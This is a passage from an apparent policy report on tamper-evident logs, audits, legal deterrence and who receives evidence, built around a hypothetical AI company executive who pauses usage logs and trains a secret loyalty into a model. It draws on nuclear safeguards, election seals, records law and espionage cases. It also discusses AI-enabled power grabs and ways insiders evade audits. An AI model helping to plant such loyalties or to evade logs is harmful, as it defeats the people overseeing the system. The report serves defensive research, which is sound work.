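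The soldiers were less united than the lawmakers. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, reports that some refused orders or deliberately stalled, while significant parts of the deployed units complied. Forethought thinks the commanders who refused probably prevented something worse. GIGA gives more credit to the opposition and to the civilians who blocked soldiers from entering the main hall, and notes that the troops arrived late. It warns that a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded.

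These explanations are hard to separate. Soldiers may have stalled because a crowd was filming them, and the crowd could hold the building partly because soldiers stalled. But the public declaration didn't protect everything. Lee had called people to the parliament, and troops took the National Election Commission's buildings, which were also on their list.

The case supports the idea that openness can defeat an insider, provided the people who see the act have some power they can use together. They may lose that power, because Davidson and colleagues argue that a ruler with loyal AI systems could replace people who strike or disobey. In the two-group example, resistance would then fail even if both groups took part, so knowing that one group was willing to resist would give the other no reason to join.

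### How nuclear inspectors measure timely detection

The Korean lawmakers had just enough time to respond, partly by luck. Nuclear inspectors have tried to calculate in advance how much time would be available.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It faces an extreme version of the insider problem, because the state it inspects owns the plant, employs the staff and can expel the inspectors. The agency cannot physically prevent diversion. Under its standard agreement, published in 1972, it instead aims for timely detection if a significant quantity of material is diverted, and for deterrence "by the risk of early detection".

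A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make one bomb. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* also estimates conversion time, the time a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon. The agency considers these times when it sets its detection goals.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
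| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Detection is timely, in the sense that matters here, if

time to detect + time to respond < time the insider needs.

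The first two rows fail this test. Inspectors could meet their one-month goal and still discover a theft of plutonium metal about three weeks after somebody had finished the bomb parts. Even where the detection goal roughly matches the conversion time, it leaves little or no time to respond. The quantities aren't cautious either, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

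Detection works best for material that still needs a lot of processing before it can be used, because that leaves time to respond. Comparing how long an insider needs with how long detection and response take would also help an AI company decide what to audit and what to lock away. Monthly audits might interrupt a project to train a secret loyalty into a model over several months, but they wouldn't stop an engineer from copying the model's weights in an afternoon.

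### North Korea removes the seals

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon, and the IAEA monitored the freeze with seals, cameras and resident inspectors. A pond at the site held about 8,000 spent fuel rods containing perhaps 25 kilograms of plutonium, or about three significant quantities.

On 12 December 2002 the government announced that it would restart the plants and asked the agency to remove its equipment. The agency asked for talks. About ten days later, North Korean staff began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras themselves, and by the end of the month the government had expelled the inspectors.

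The agency aimed to detect a diversion of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and in this case it knew almost immediately. In February 2003 its board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which met in April and took no action. North Korea later said it had finished extracting the plutonium that summer. It tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later.

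The evidence met four of the five conditions about as well as evidence can. It existed, it survived, it reached the most powerful body available, and nobody misunderstood it. The response still didn't come in time, although more than three years and nine months passed between the first broken seal and the test. China opposed pressuring North Korea through the Council, the United States was about to invade Iraq, and any attack on Yongbyon risked a war within artillery range of Seoul. Negotiations began in August 2003, but several rounds failed to stop the programme.

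The seals were of some use. For eight years the rods stayed in the pond, and North Korea could not reprocess them without revealing that it was doing so. It is hard to say how much of that restraint came from the seals, because the 1994 agreement also promised fuel oil and two new reactors. The comparison with Seoul suggests that more warning time may not be enough. The lawmakers there had less than three hours but could end martial law with a vote, while the Council had years but no measure that its members would agree to use.

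### Detecting a false result and recovering the true one

A response that comes too late to stop an act may still undo it. *On the Notion of "Software Independence" in Voting Systems* (2006), by Ronald Rivest and John Wack, defines a voting system as software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election's outcome. The system is strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the outcome without holding the election again.

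Paper ballots that voters have checked meet the stronger standard, because officials can count them by hand. In November 2004, an electronic voting system in Carteret County, North Carolina, ran out of memory and lost more than 4,400 votes. Officials knew roughly how many votes were missing, but they had no paper record of whom those voters had chosen. The margin in the statewide race for agriculture commissioner was smaller than the number of lost votes, so officials knew about the error but could not tell who had won.

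The log fingerprint in the running example has the same limit. It can show that someone removed entries from the usage log, but the auditor can't reconstruct a week of sessions from a 256-bit number. The auditor could recover the missing entries from a full copy of the log kept outside the company.

Even that wouldn't reverse what the executive had done with the model. If the executive used it to train a secret loyalty into the company's next system, engineers could go back to a version from before the tampering, provided somebody had kept one and could identify it. If the executive used it to obtain trade secrets, the executive would still know them after any backup was restored. A designer therefore has to ask whether people could undo the harm, as well as whether they could restore the record.

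### When evidence cannot replace prevention

Evidence is a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible, when a single act is enough to cause it, or when the insider succeeds before anyone can respond. Davidson and colleagues describe a case that could meet all three conditions. Someone who seized power with AI could eventually use it to replace even the allies who helped, and might stay in power indefinitely, in which case no later election or trial would make up for a slow response.

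Tamper evidence is sometimes enough to guard against irreversible harm. If a plan takes a year and leaves visible signs in the second month, people have ten months to stop it. They have to act within those months because they can't repair the damage afterwards.

A violation that takes only a single act is harder to deal with because there is no earlier step to notice. Spot checks are especially weak against it. If each violation has a one-in-ten chance of being detected, an insider who needs twenty will probably be caught, but one who needs only one has a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed. Copying a model's weights is such a single act, and once a copy is outside the company, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy made from it.

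Whether a response comes in time depends on how long the insider needs and how quickly the organisation can act. An executive who needs two days will finish before a board that meets every six weeks, but not before a duty officer who can cut off access within an hour. Engineers tend to work on faster detection, although in many organisations the delay comes from getting someone to decide.

### Compulsory delay

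Another option is to slow the insider down. By the 1870s, American bank robbers had learned to take cashiers hostage at night and force them to reveal the vault's combination. In that decade, the locksmith James Sargent began selling a time lock that kept the vault shut until a set hour, even if a cashier had every key and dialled the correct combination.

A compulsory delay has a similar effect on insiders who hold the keys legitimately. In the hypothetical company, the executive could request unlogged use of the model, and the system would notify the auditor and the board at once but withhold access for a fixed period. The notice alone would only provide evidence, but the delay makes it partly preventive, because anyone with the authority to object could do so before the executive used the model.

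Suppose the executive needs two days with the model, and on each day there is a one-in-ten chance that someone who has received the evidence will step in. Without a waiting period, the chance of a response in time is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. The table shows how this chance changes when a waiting period is added. Its last column is that chance multiplied by the invented figures used earlier for the other four conditions.

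| Waiting period | Chance that someone acts in time | Chance that all five conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 7 days | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 14 days | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 30 days | 0.97 | 0.26 |

A seven-day wait triples the chance of a timely response. Extending the wait beyond a month adds almost nothing, because the weak points are in other steps. The automatic notice could remove several of them. If it made recording, survival and delivery practically certain, only understanding (0.7) and timely action (0.61 with a seven-day wait) would remain in doubt, and the chance of a timely response would be 0.7 × 0.61, or about 0.43.

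The figures assume that the insider can't change the waiting period. If the executive can order an engineer to shorten it, the executive can disable this safeguard too. A sensible rule is that any change to the waiting period takes effect only after the full existing period has passed.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes a delay of this kind by requiring a state to give three months' notice before it withdraws. North Korea gave notice in March 1993. During the notice period, talks with the United States led it to suspend its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. But in January 2003 North Korea announced that it was resuming the old countdown and would be out of the treaty the next day. Other governments disputed this, with little practical effect. To prevent this, drafters of a waiting period should specify that the full period starts again when a suspended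 request is resumed.

A delay can also hold up an engineer who needs unrestricted access quickly to investigate a dangerous fault, so a company that makes everyone wait a week will soon want an emergency exception. The executive can then falsely claim an emergency to avoid the wait. Requiring more approvals for the fast route helps only if some of the approvers don't work for the executive.

### Acts that look routine and acts that come in pieces

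People may see an overt act without recognising it as a violation. When Yoon's security chief had three secure phones wiped, he called it a response to a security incident, and two courts disagreed about whether to believe him. North Korea said it was restarting its reactor to generate electricity, although the reactor was too small to supply much.

The usual remedy is to agree beforehand on what counts as a violation. If the company announces that any gap of more than an hour in the log is a violation unless the auditor has approved it, the executive's explanation matters less. This meets Leeson and Suarez's condition that a rule be clear and public. The rule will cause some false alarms, and too many would teach people to ignore a real one.

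Small steps are harder to respond to. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo argues that open coups and blatant election-day fraud have become less common since the Cold War. Elected leaders more often weaken the checks on their power one at a time, through courts, legislatures and referendums, and each change may be legal. She calls this executive aggrandisement and gives Turkey and Ecuador as examples. She argues that these gradual changes often lack a single shocking event that would bring people out to resist.

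In the two-group example, each group lost 3 units when the ruler broke the promise, and would lose 1 by resisting. If the ruler takes the same 3 units in six steps of 0.5, no single step is worth resisting, even for a group that is certain the other will join in. Resisting is worthwhile only for those who see the first step as the start of a series, and reasonable people will disagree about whether it is.

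Each unopposed step may also make the next one easier. Little (2017), in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, models officers who will join a coup only if others do. Once a regime has survived an attempt, they all know that it is fairly strong, and they may hold back later, however dissatisfied they become. Similarly, if the executive pauses the log for an afternoon and nobody objects, every employee sees that the others stayed silent and could become less willing to object the next time.

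A limit on the total can catch what limits on single steps miss. The company could add up the hours the log was off each year and require a public explanation once the total passed ten. The executive could still stop at nine, but nine hours spread over a year are much less useful than a full week with the log off.

### Insiders who hurry once exposed

Exposure can also make an insider more dangerous. In the earlier deterrence model, the insider lost 50 units by failing and gained 100 by succeeding. Suppose an exposed insider will lose 50 unless they succeed. They then lose 50 if they stop and at most 50 if they carry on, so even a one-in-a-hundred chance of success makes it better to carry on.

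North Korea's conduct in 2002 may be an example. In October, American officials confronted the government with evidence of a secret uranium programme. In November, the United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments, and in December North Korea broke the seals. The confrontation gave it less to lose by doing so openly, though it might have broken them eventually anyway.

A cheaper way out would change the calculation. If an exposed insider who stops loses only 10 units, carrying on pays only if

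100s − 50(1 − s) > −10,

which means that the chance of success, s, must be above about 0.27. The drawback is that leniency also makes it cheaper to try and see what happens. A compulsory delay avoids some of this trade-off, because an insider who is still waiting for access gains nothing by hurrying.

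## Legal exposure and its limits

In the deterrence model, an insider who fails loses a fixed 50 units. For most insiders, the law determines much of that loss, because prosecutors can seek prison terms and courts can award damages. The law can also strengthen the evidence by making a missing record suspicious and giving the people who helped remove it a reason to talk.

### What a gap means when the law requires a record

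A missing week in a log is weak evidence of misuse if weeks often go missing for innocent reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that over 1,000 weeks the chief executive of the hypothetical company misuses the guardrail-free model in 50, and has the log paused in 30 of those. If logging also fails innocently in 30 percent of the other 950 weeks, the auditor finds 315 gaps, and only about one in ten hides misuse. Now suppose the law requires a complete log, and the company cuts innocent failures to 2 percent to avoid fines. The auditor then finds 49 gaps, of which 30, or about three in five, hide misuse, so an innocent explanation for any one gap is much less believable.

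American stockbrokers already have a duty of this kind under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025), from the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, gives the full text. Firms must keep some records, such as the daily list of trades, for at least six years, and others, including business emails, for at least three. A firm that keeps them electronically can either store them in a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable format" or use a system that allows changes but keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every modification and deletion, when it happened and, if applicable, who made it, and must allow the original to be re-created. Either way, the firm must have a backup and be able to give regulators any record immediately.

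Until October 2022, the SEC required broker-dealers to keep electronic records in unalterable storage, which prevents tampering. It now also accepts an audit trail, which makes tampering evident. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that this option lets many firms use their ordinary business systems. The old rule also required each firm to engage an outside party who could download the records and who promised in writing to help regulators get them. Now one of the firm's own senior executives can make that promise and rely on staff who report to that executive. This is cheaper, but it can remove the only key holder who doesn't work for the firm's leaders, which is a problem if those leaders are the suspects.

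Rule 17a-4 doesn't cover an AI company's usage log. Under an equivalent rule for such logs, an executive who ordered the log paused for a week would put the company in breach, whatever happened that week. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because employees, including senior managers, had discussed business on personal phones without keeping the messages. The SEC didn't have to show what the missing messages contained.

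### Destroying records as a crime

Congress passed a much broader law in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Section 1519 of Title 18 of the US Code applies to anyone who "knowingly alters, destroys, mutilates, conceals, covers up, falsifies, or makes a false entry" in a record, document or tangible object (Civic Source, *18 U.S.C. § 1519*, 2026). The person must intend to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation or proper administration of a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, or a bankruptcy case. The law also covers acts in contemplation of such a matter. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

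*19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knowingly altered, destroyed, concealed or falsified a record and intended to obstruct an actual or contemplated investigation. Obstruction must be a substantial purpose but needn't be the main one. The defendant needn't know that the matter is federal.

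Neither element requires proof of the act that the record would have revealed. Prosecutors could win a conviction for deleting the entries without ever learning what the chief executive asked the model to do. The offence of making a false entry also covers lies that cryptography can't detect, such as labelling a session as a safety test to mislead a federal investigator.

Prosecutors must prove that the destruction took place. The Ninth Circuit's instruction cites the case of Katakis, a defendant who meant to delete emails. The court upheld his acquittal because the government hadn't proved that he succeeded, and moving emails to a "deleted items" folder didn't count as concealing them. The auditor's log fingerprint would help here because it can prove that someone altered the log, though not who did it.

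Martha Stewart's 2004 trial, under older laws, shows that a cover-up can be easier to prove than the conduct behind it. Prosecutors never charged Stewart with criminal insider trading over a share sale, and the judge threw out a securities fraud charge. The jury still convicted her of conspiracy, obstruction and making false statements. Her assistant testified that Stewart had changed the log entry for a phone message from her broker, then almost immediately asked the assistant to restore it.

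### When a court assumes the worst

In civil lawsuits, a missing record can count against whoever lost it. *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (Allman, 2024) describes Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the uniform standard that US federal courts have applied to electronic records since December 2015. The rule applies if a party should have preserved information because a lawsuit was under way or expected, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace it through further requests for evidence. The court's powers then depend on what it finds.

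| What the court finds | What it may do |
|---|---|
| The loss harms another party's case | Order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm |
| The party intended to deprive another party of the information's use in the lawsuit | Presume the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter a default judgment |

Google faced such an inference in 2023, in a lawsuit by the game developer Epic. Google's chat software deleted many internal messages after 24 hours unless employees chose to keep them, and the company left that choice to them during the lawsuit. The judge told the jurors that they could infer that the deleted messages would have hurt Google. Epic won, but it is unclear how much the inference contributed.

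Suppose a customer sues the hypothetical AI company, alleging that the chief executive used the guardrail-free model to steal trade secrets. If the executive had the log entries deleted after learning of the dispute, the jury might be allowed to assume that the deleted entries showed the theft. If the auditor has a full copy of the log, the rule allowing that assumption doesn't apply because nothing is lost, and the customer can use the entries as evidence.

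The inference is limited as a deterrent because it hurts the company being sued, and an executive who fears prison may be quite willing to let shareholders lose a lawsuit.

### Helpers with something to lose

Section 1519 applies to "whoever" destroys the record, including an administrator acting on the chief executive's orders, if the administrator shares the intent to obstruct. Suppose wiping the log and its backups takes three administrators, each of whom would independently obey with probability 0.8. The chance that all three obey is 0.8³, or about 0.51. If fear of prosecution lowers each probability to 0.6, the chance falls to about 0.22.

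A subordinate who wants to refuse can also cite the law, as the South Korean official did when he warned of legal problems with deleting the commanders' call logs. Those who obey have reason to worry afterwards that another helper will talk first, because prosecutors often offer leniency to a helper who testifies. Laws that protect whistleblowers also make talking safer.

### Randomly audited mayors in Brazil

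Starting in 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller, the CGU, chose municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spent federal money. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent one to two weeks checking accounts and inspecting public works. The CGU published each report online and sent it to federal prosecutors, the federal police, the local judiciary and the municipal council, so a mayor had little chance of suppressing it.

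Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption*, used the lottery as an experiment, comparing municipalities that the CGU had audited before with those facing their first audit in the same round. Because the lottery had chosen both groups at random, the difference between them shows the effect of the earlier audit. Previously audited municipalities had about 8 percent fewer acts of corruption, such as diverting funds or using fake receipts, but mismanagement did not measurably fall.

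The figure probably understates the programme's effect, because mayors in the comparison group could learn from audits elsewhere. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by about 7.5 percent in places with a local AM radio station, but had no effect in places without local media. A political activist's blog reported that a neighbouring mayor left in a small plane when the radio announced one mayor's arrest in 2010.

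An audit also raised the likelihood of later legal action, meaning a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction for corruption, by about 20 percent, or about 30 additional actions on a base of 140. The effect was concentrated in municipalities with their own judicial district, where the increase was 35 percent. The same kind of evidence apparently had more effect where a court was nearby.

Avis and colleagues examined whether audits reduce corruption because mayors fear the courts or because they fear voters. Brazilian mayors can't seek a third consecutive term, so second-term mayors have less to fear from voters. If elections explained most of the effect, audits should have changed first-term mayors much more, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference. Using a model of how mayors and voters behave, they estimated that 72 percent of the reduction in corruption came from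 mayors' fear of legal consequences, 28 percent from their fear of losing re-election, and less than 1 percent from voters replacing corrupt mayors with better ones.

The split is uncertain because some of the comparisons between groups of mayors were imprecise, and the "legal" share includes other deterrents unrelated to elections, such as damage to reputation. Mayors may also have learned to hide corruption better, although tests found no sign that they had switched methods or moved spending to other sectors. The reduction was also modest, given that the programme's auditors found that about 30 percent of the money they examined had been diverted.

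Olken's audits in Indonesia worked best where village heads faced re-election, which seems to suggest that elections mattered more than legal exposure. One likely reason is that those audits mostly found procedural lapses, whereas nearly three quarters of the irregularities in a typical Brazilian audit involved corruption. Legal exposure can deter only if the evidence would support a legal case. Neither the Indonesian village heads nor the Brazilian mayors had power over their auditors.

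### Proving intent

Both section 1519 and the adverse inference depend on intent. The 2015 version of Rule 37(e) replaced a looser test, a "culpable state of mind", with the stricter "intent to deprive" (Allman, 2020). In *Fowler v. Tenth Planet, Inc.*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland noted that even gross negligence isn't enough for the severe penalties. An executive who, long before any dispute, sets the log to delete itself every two days can say that the purpose was to save storage. If the executive gives the order in person, there may be no record of its purpose.

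Courts can still infer intent from circumstances. A deletion the day after the auditor asks a question is hard to explain as routine cleanup, and Korean prosecutors relied heavily on timing in the case of the three wiped phones. The company can make innocent explanations harder to believe by fixing a retention period in advance and requiring written notice to the auditor before anyone departs from it. Regulators can also enforce a duty like Rule 17a-4 without proving a bad motive, though the usual result is a fine that the company pays.

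### Records that nobody has to make

Section 1519 doesn't list failing to create a record among the acts it prohibits, so an executive who has the log paused before the first session may have destroyed nothing. Most companies can decide which internal activities to log. Even for stockbrokers, the audit trail covers only final records that the rules require, not drafts, according to the law firm WilmerHale's guide *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). A broker needs an audit trail for the daily list of trades, but not for each update to the information during the day.

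Advanced AI may make such edges easier to find. Davidson and colleagues warn that leaders with exclusive access to it could use it to identify legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. They could presumably use it to look for weaknesses in a record-keeping law too.

A legislature can close this gap by requiring people to create the record as well as keep it, as a companion rule does for stockbrokers' daily lists of trades. A contract can do the same on a smaller scale. A large customer could insist that the company log every use of the guardrail-free model and report any outage to the auditor within an hour. If the executive then paused the log, the customer could sue the company for breach of contract, and the executive couldn't rewrite the contract without the customer's consent.

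### Why a company might prefer not to log

Anyone who sues a company can ask the court for its logs. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. In November, the judge ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Those were customers' conversations, but an internal usage log could be just as useful to an opponent.

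Legal exposure can discourage companies from keeping the evidence needed to hold them liable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detailed log saves a company $2 million a year by discouraging misuse but adds $5 million a year in expected legal costs. The company will do without the log unless it expects this to cost more than $3 million a year in other ways. It has little reason to consider the harm misuse does to outsiders, who would struggle to prove their case without the log. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and companies also have good reasons to keep logs, such as finding faults and defending themselves against false accusations.

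Aviation offers a possible compromise. US law requires airliners to carry cockpit voice recorders, but limits how parties to a lawsuit can obtain the recordings and bars crash investigators from releasing the audio to the public. These limits give pilots less to fear from being recorded. Legislators could similarly require AI companies to log all use of guardrail-free models, while keeping those logs out of unrelated disputes over copyright or patents. The exemption would need careful limits, because an executive accused of misuse would try to claim it.

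### Staff who were allowed to be there

Deleting a log may be easier to prosecute than subverting the model. Banerjee and Aarne note that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if an insider works for a foreign government. Otherwise, they expect prosecutors to turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. To their knowledge, no court has tested whether that law covers employees who subvert a model through their legitimate access.

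The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* gives such employees an argument. A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the Act, because his job entitled him to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. An executive with permission to use the guardrail-free model could make the same argument.

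But the Act separately forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation, and its definition of damage includes impairing the integrity of data or a program. In 2017, an appeals court upheld Michael Thomas's conviction under this provision. Thomas, a Texas IT administrator, had deleted his employer's backup files and argued that deleting files was part of his job. Prosecutors might argue that training a secret loyalty into a model damages it. The chief executive would have a better defence than Thomas did, because chief executives often decide what their staff are authorised to do. A board could weaken that defence by stating in writing that nobody at the company, including the chief executive, may train a model to serve one person.

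### Presidents, immunity and pardons

A head of state may have protections that no company executive has. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and no immunity for unofficial acts. To overcome the presumption, prosecutors must show that the charge poses no danger of intruding on the authority and functions of the executive branch. The case arose from charges that Donald Trump had conspired to overturn the 2020 election.

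The ruling also bars judges from examining a president's motives when they decide whether an act was official, and bars prosecutors from introducing testimony or private records of the president or advisers that probe immune conduct. If a president ordered officials to wipe the log of a government AI system and a court treated the order as an immune official act, even a perfect record of the order might never reach a jury. Justice Sotomayor (2024), in *Trump v. United States*, objected in dissent that the majority had made any use of official power immune "for any purpose, even the most corrupt". The majority answered that the president is not above the law and that not everything a president does is official.

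A later dispute shows that the limits on evidence may matter even in a case about private conduct. In May 2024, a New York jury convicted Trump of 34 counts of falsifying business records to hide a hush-money payment. Good Morning America's *Trump waited 'too long' to seek moving hush money conviction* (2026) notes that Trump cannot pardon himself for a state conviction, but he has tried to move the case to federal court. In November 2025 an appeals court told federal trial judge Alvin Hellerstein to consider whether the jury had seen evidence of immune official acts. Hellerstein again refused to move the case in August 2026, holding that covering up an affair could not be an official act, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Loses Bid to Move NY Hush Money Case to Federal Court* (2026). Newsday's *Federal appeals court gives President Donald Trump a path to erasing hush* (2026) reported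 that the appeals court revived the attempt on 23 November and that Trump can now seek dismissal on immunity grounds. The ruling did not itself overturn the conviction.

Pardons weaken the legal pressure on helpers. In December 1992, President George H. W. Bush pardoned former defence secretary Caspar Weinberger less than two weeks before he was due to stand trial over the Iran arms affair. The charges included lying about notes Weinberger had kept. An official who expects such a pardon has much less reason to refuse an order to destroy records. The head of an AI company who is friendly with the president might also expect one.

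These protections still leave some exposure. The 2024 ruling gives immunity to presidents but not to the officials who carry out their orders, and a presidential pardon doesn't cover state crimes. Immunity rules also differ in other countries, as Yoon's prison sentence shows. In the United States, the limits on evidence apply to criminal trials, so Congress can still use the same records in an impeachment. If Congress chooses to seek testimony, a pardon can even make a helper more useful as a witness, because someone who no longer risks prosecution generally can't refuse to testify on self-incrimination grounds.

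## Who must receive the evidence

Congress can make a pardoned official testify, but only if it chooses to. Nearly everyone else who might receive a tamper-evident record can also choose whether to act on it. In the hypothetical AI company, the auditor may discover that the usage log no longer matches its fingerprint. Whether the chief executive has anything to fear then depends on who the auditor is, whom the auditor can tell and what those people are willing to do.

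To be useful against an insider at the top, a recipient needs:

- access to the evidence by a route the insider can't cut
- enough attention to look at it
- the skill to work out what it means
- a reason to care
- the power to act, or to reach someone who has that power
- protection from dismissal, bribes and threats

Few recipients meet all six requirements. The police in Seoul had a warrant and every reason to use it, but for five months they couldn't access the secure-phone server. The UN Security Council had great legal power and clear evidence of North Korea's broken seals, but its members wouldn't agree to use that power. Failures to meet the other requirements can be less visible.

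### Public logs that nobody read

Websites and other online services prove their identity with certificates, which are files signed by certificate authorities. In 2011 intruders hacked the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that show which certificates each authority has issued. The real owner of an address can use the logs to find false certificates for it, although the logs don't stop an authority from issuing them.

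Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina CA, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025. Fina revoked several within minutes, but one from September 2024 stayed valid for six weeks and one from May 2025 for more than three months. All twelve appeared in public logs, but nobody seems to have raised the alarm until 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first was issued, when someone posted about the problem on the website Hacker News.

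Few organisations were better placed to notice the certificates than Cloudflare, which operates some of the logs and runs a monitor that warns customers about false certificates for their domains. But the monitor didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to numeric addresses. Cloudflare also had too many names and certificates for its staff to review by hand, and it hadn't switched on alerts for all its domains because they were so noisy. Staff then misjudged two reports from outsiders, on 2 and 3 September. They finally noticed Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025), a message sent to a public mailing list on 3 September, which warned that three of the certificates were still valid.

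Cloudflare replied about half an hour after that message. It couldn't revoke the certificates itself, so it contacted Fina and Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the remaining ones the next morning, less than a day after the right people had read the evidence.

Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, and Fina said its staff had entered the wrong address during internal tests. A dishonest authority might have kept the certificates out of the logs, because most software that uses the 1.1.1.1 service doesn't require proof of logging.

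The FBI had a similar problem with a real spy, Robert Hanssen, an agent who sold secrets to Moscow on and off between 1979 and 2001 and contributed to the execution of at least three American sources. He searched the FBI's case system for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages, to see whether anyone suspected him. He also searched for sensitive spy cases. A later review by DOJ OIG, the US Justice Department's inspector general, counted thousands of these searches in all. The system could audit them, and department rules required that function, but the FBI reviewed the audit trails only after an allegation of wrongdoing, and there was none. In 1999 Hanssen's searches led him to the investigation into his own spying, where investigators had settled on an innocent CIA officer.

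People at the FBI had also seen warning signs. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, another FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash. The supervisor dismissed the report, partly because no procedure required him to pass it on. Later, FBI computer specialists caught Hanssen trying to install password-breaking software. Hanssen said he had needed it to connect a colour printer, and nothing happened to him.

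Cloudflare had more alerts than it could read, while the FBI read nothing until somebody complained. An auditor of a guardrail-free model should have an easier job, because few people should be using it. If it has fifty sessions in a month, the auditor can read every one. Waiting for an allegation, as the FBI did, makes little sense when the suspect runs the company, because most employees would be afraid to make one.

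### Seals that few people can read

Some recipients can't tell what the evidence shows. Princeton computer scientist Andrew Appel examined New Jersey's voting machines as an expert witness in a lawsuit and describes them in Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*. Poll workers were supposed to write down the serial number of the plastic seal on each machine's vote cartridge. Dozens of official reports showed that they forgot about half the time, and without the number nobody could tell an original seal from a replacement.

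Appel told the court that the seals could protect the vote-counting software only under five conditions:

1. The seals are in place whenever an attacker might have access.
2. Nobody can remove the vote cartridge without leaving evidence on its seal.
3. Nobody can open the cover over the circuit board without removing that seal.
4. Written records reliably reveal a seal with a different number.
5. Nobody can get a second seal with the same number.

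New Jersey met none of these requirements. Counties tended to reuse serial numbers, so an attacker could obtain a fresh seal that matched the old one. One cover had a hole for a seal marked "DO NOT REMOVE", but the seal was missing. Appel thinks a repairman probably removed it to change the batteries.

The state added seals in October 2008, and Appel defeated them. In January 2009 it announced a different set. Appel writes on the blog Freedom to Tinker that, working on samples in his basement, he figured out how to defeat all the new seals in a day or two. He used packing tape and a razor blade to defeat the tamper-indicating tape.

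Even with better seals, the question of who should inspect them would remain. In Princeton CITP's *Why seals can't secure elections* (2011), Appel argues that voters and losing candidates need the assurance as much as election officials do, because the votes may remove the government from office. Corrupt officials could hire corrupt inspectors, deliberately choose incompetent ones or fail to train them. An inspector needs long training on each kind of seal, and Appel doubts that training members of the public and witnesses from every party would be practical.

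Appel contrasts this with a typical polling place of the 1890s. Witnesses from all the parties saw that the ballot box was empty, then stayed beside it all day. A bell rang each time someone inserted a ballot, and the witnesses watched the count. They needed no seals or special training, and each party had a reason to watch the others.

A log fingerprint is easier to inspect than a plastic seal, since anyone with the right software gets the same answer. But software can't determine whether a failed disk caused a forty-minute gap in the log at two in the morning. To judge that, the auditor has to know how often the disks fail and what the executive was working on. An executive who wants a weak audit might therefore choose a respectable firm that has never examined an AI company.

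### The price of a judge and of a television channel

In the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of Peru's secret police, largely ran the country in the name of President Alberto Fujimori. Peru had courts, opposition parties and private television, and Montesinos bribed people in all of them. He demanded receipts and filmed the meetings. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used those records to compare the bribes he paid.

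| Who took the bribes | Usual monthly payment | Estimated monthly total | How many Montesinos needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | $250,000, a rough guess | Three of five on the Supreme Court, and some lower judges |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Less than $300,000 | Ten opposition members of Congress |
| Television owners | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest bribes | More than $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

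McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, and they explain this mainly by bargaining power. Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos could choose which of the 69 opposition members to approach. He paid twelve to change parties, two more than he needed, so none of them could demand more by threatening to leave. But a single independent television channel could expose him no matter how many others he had bought.

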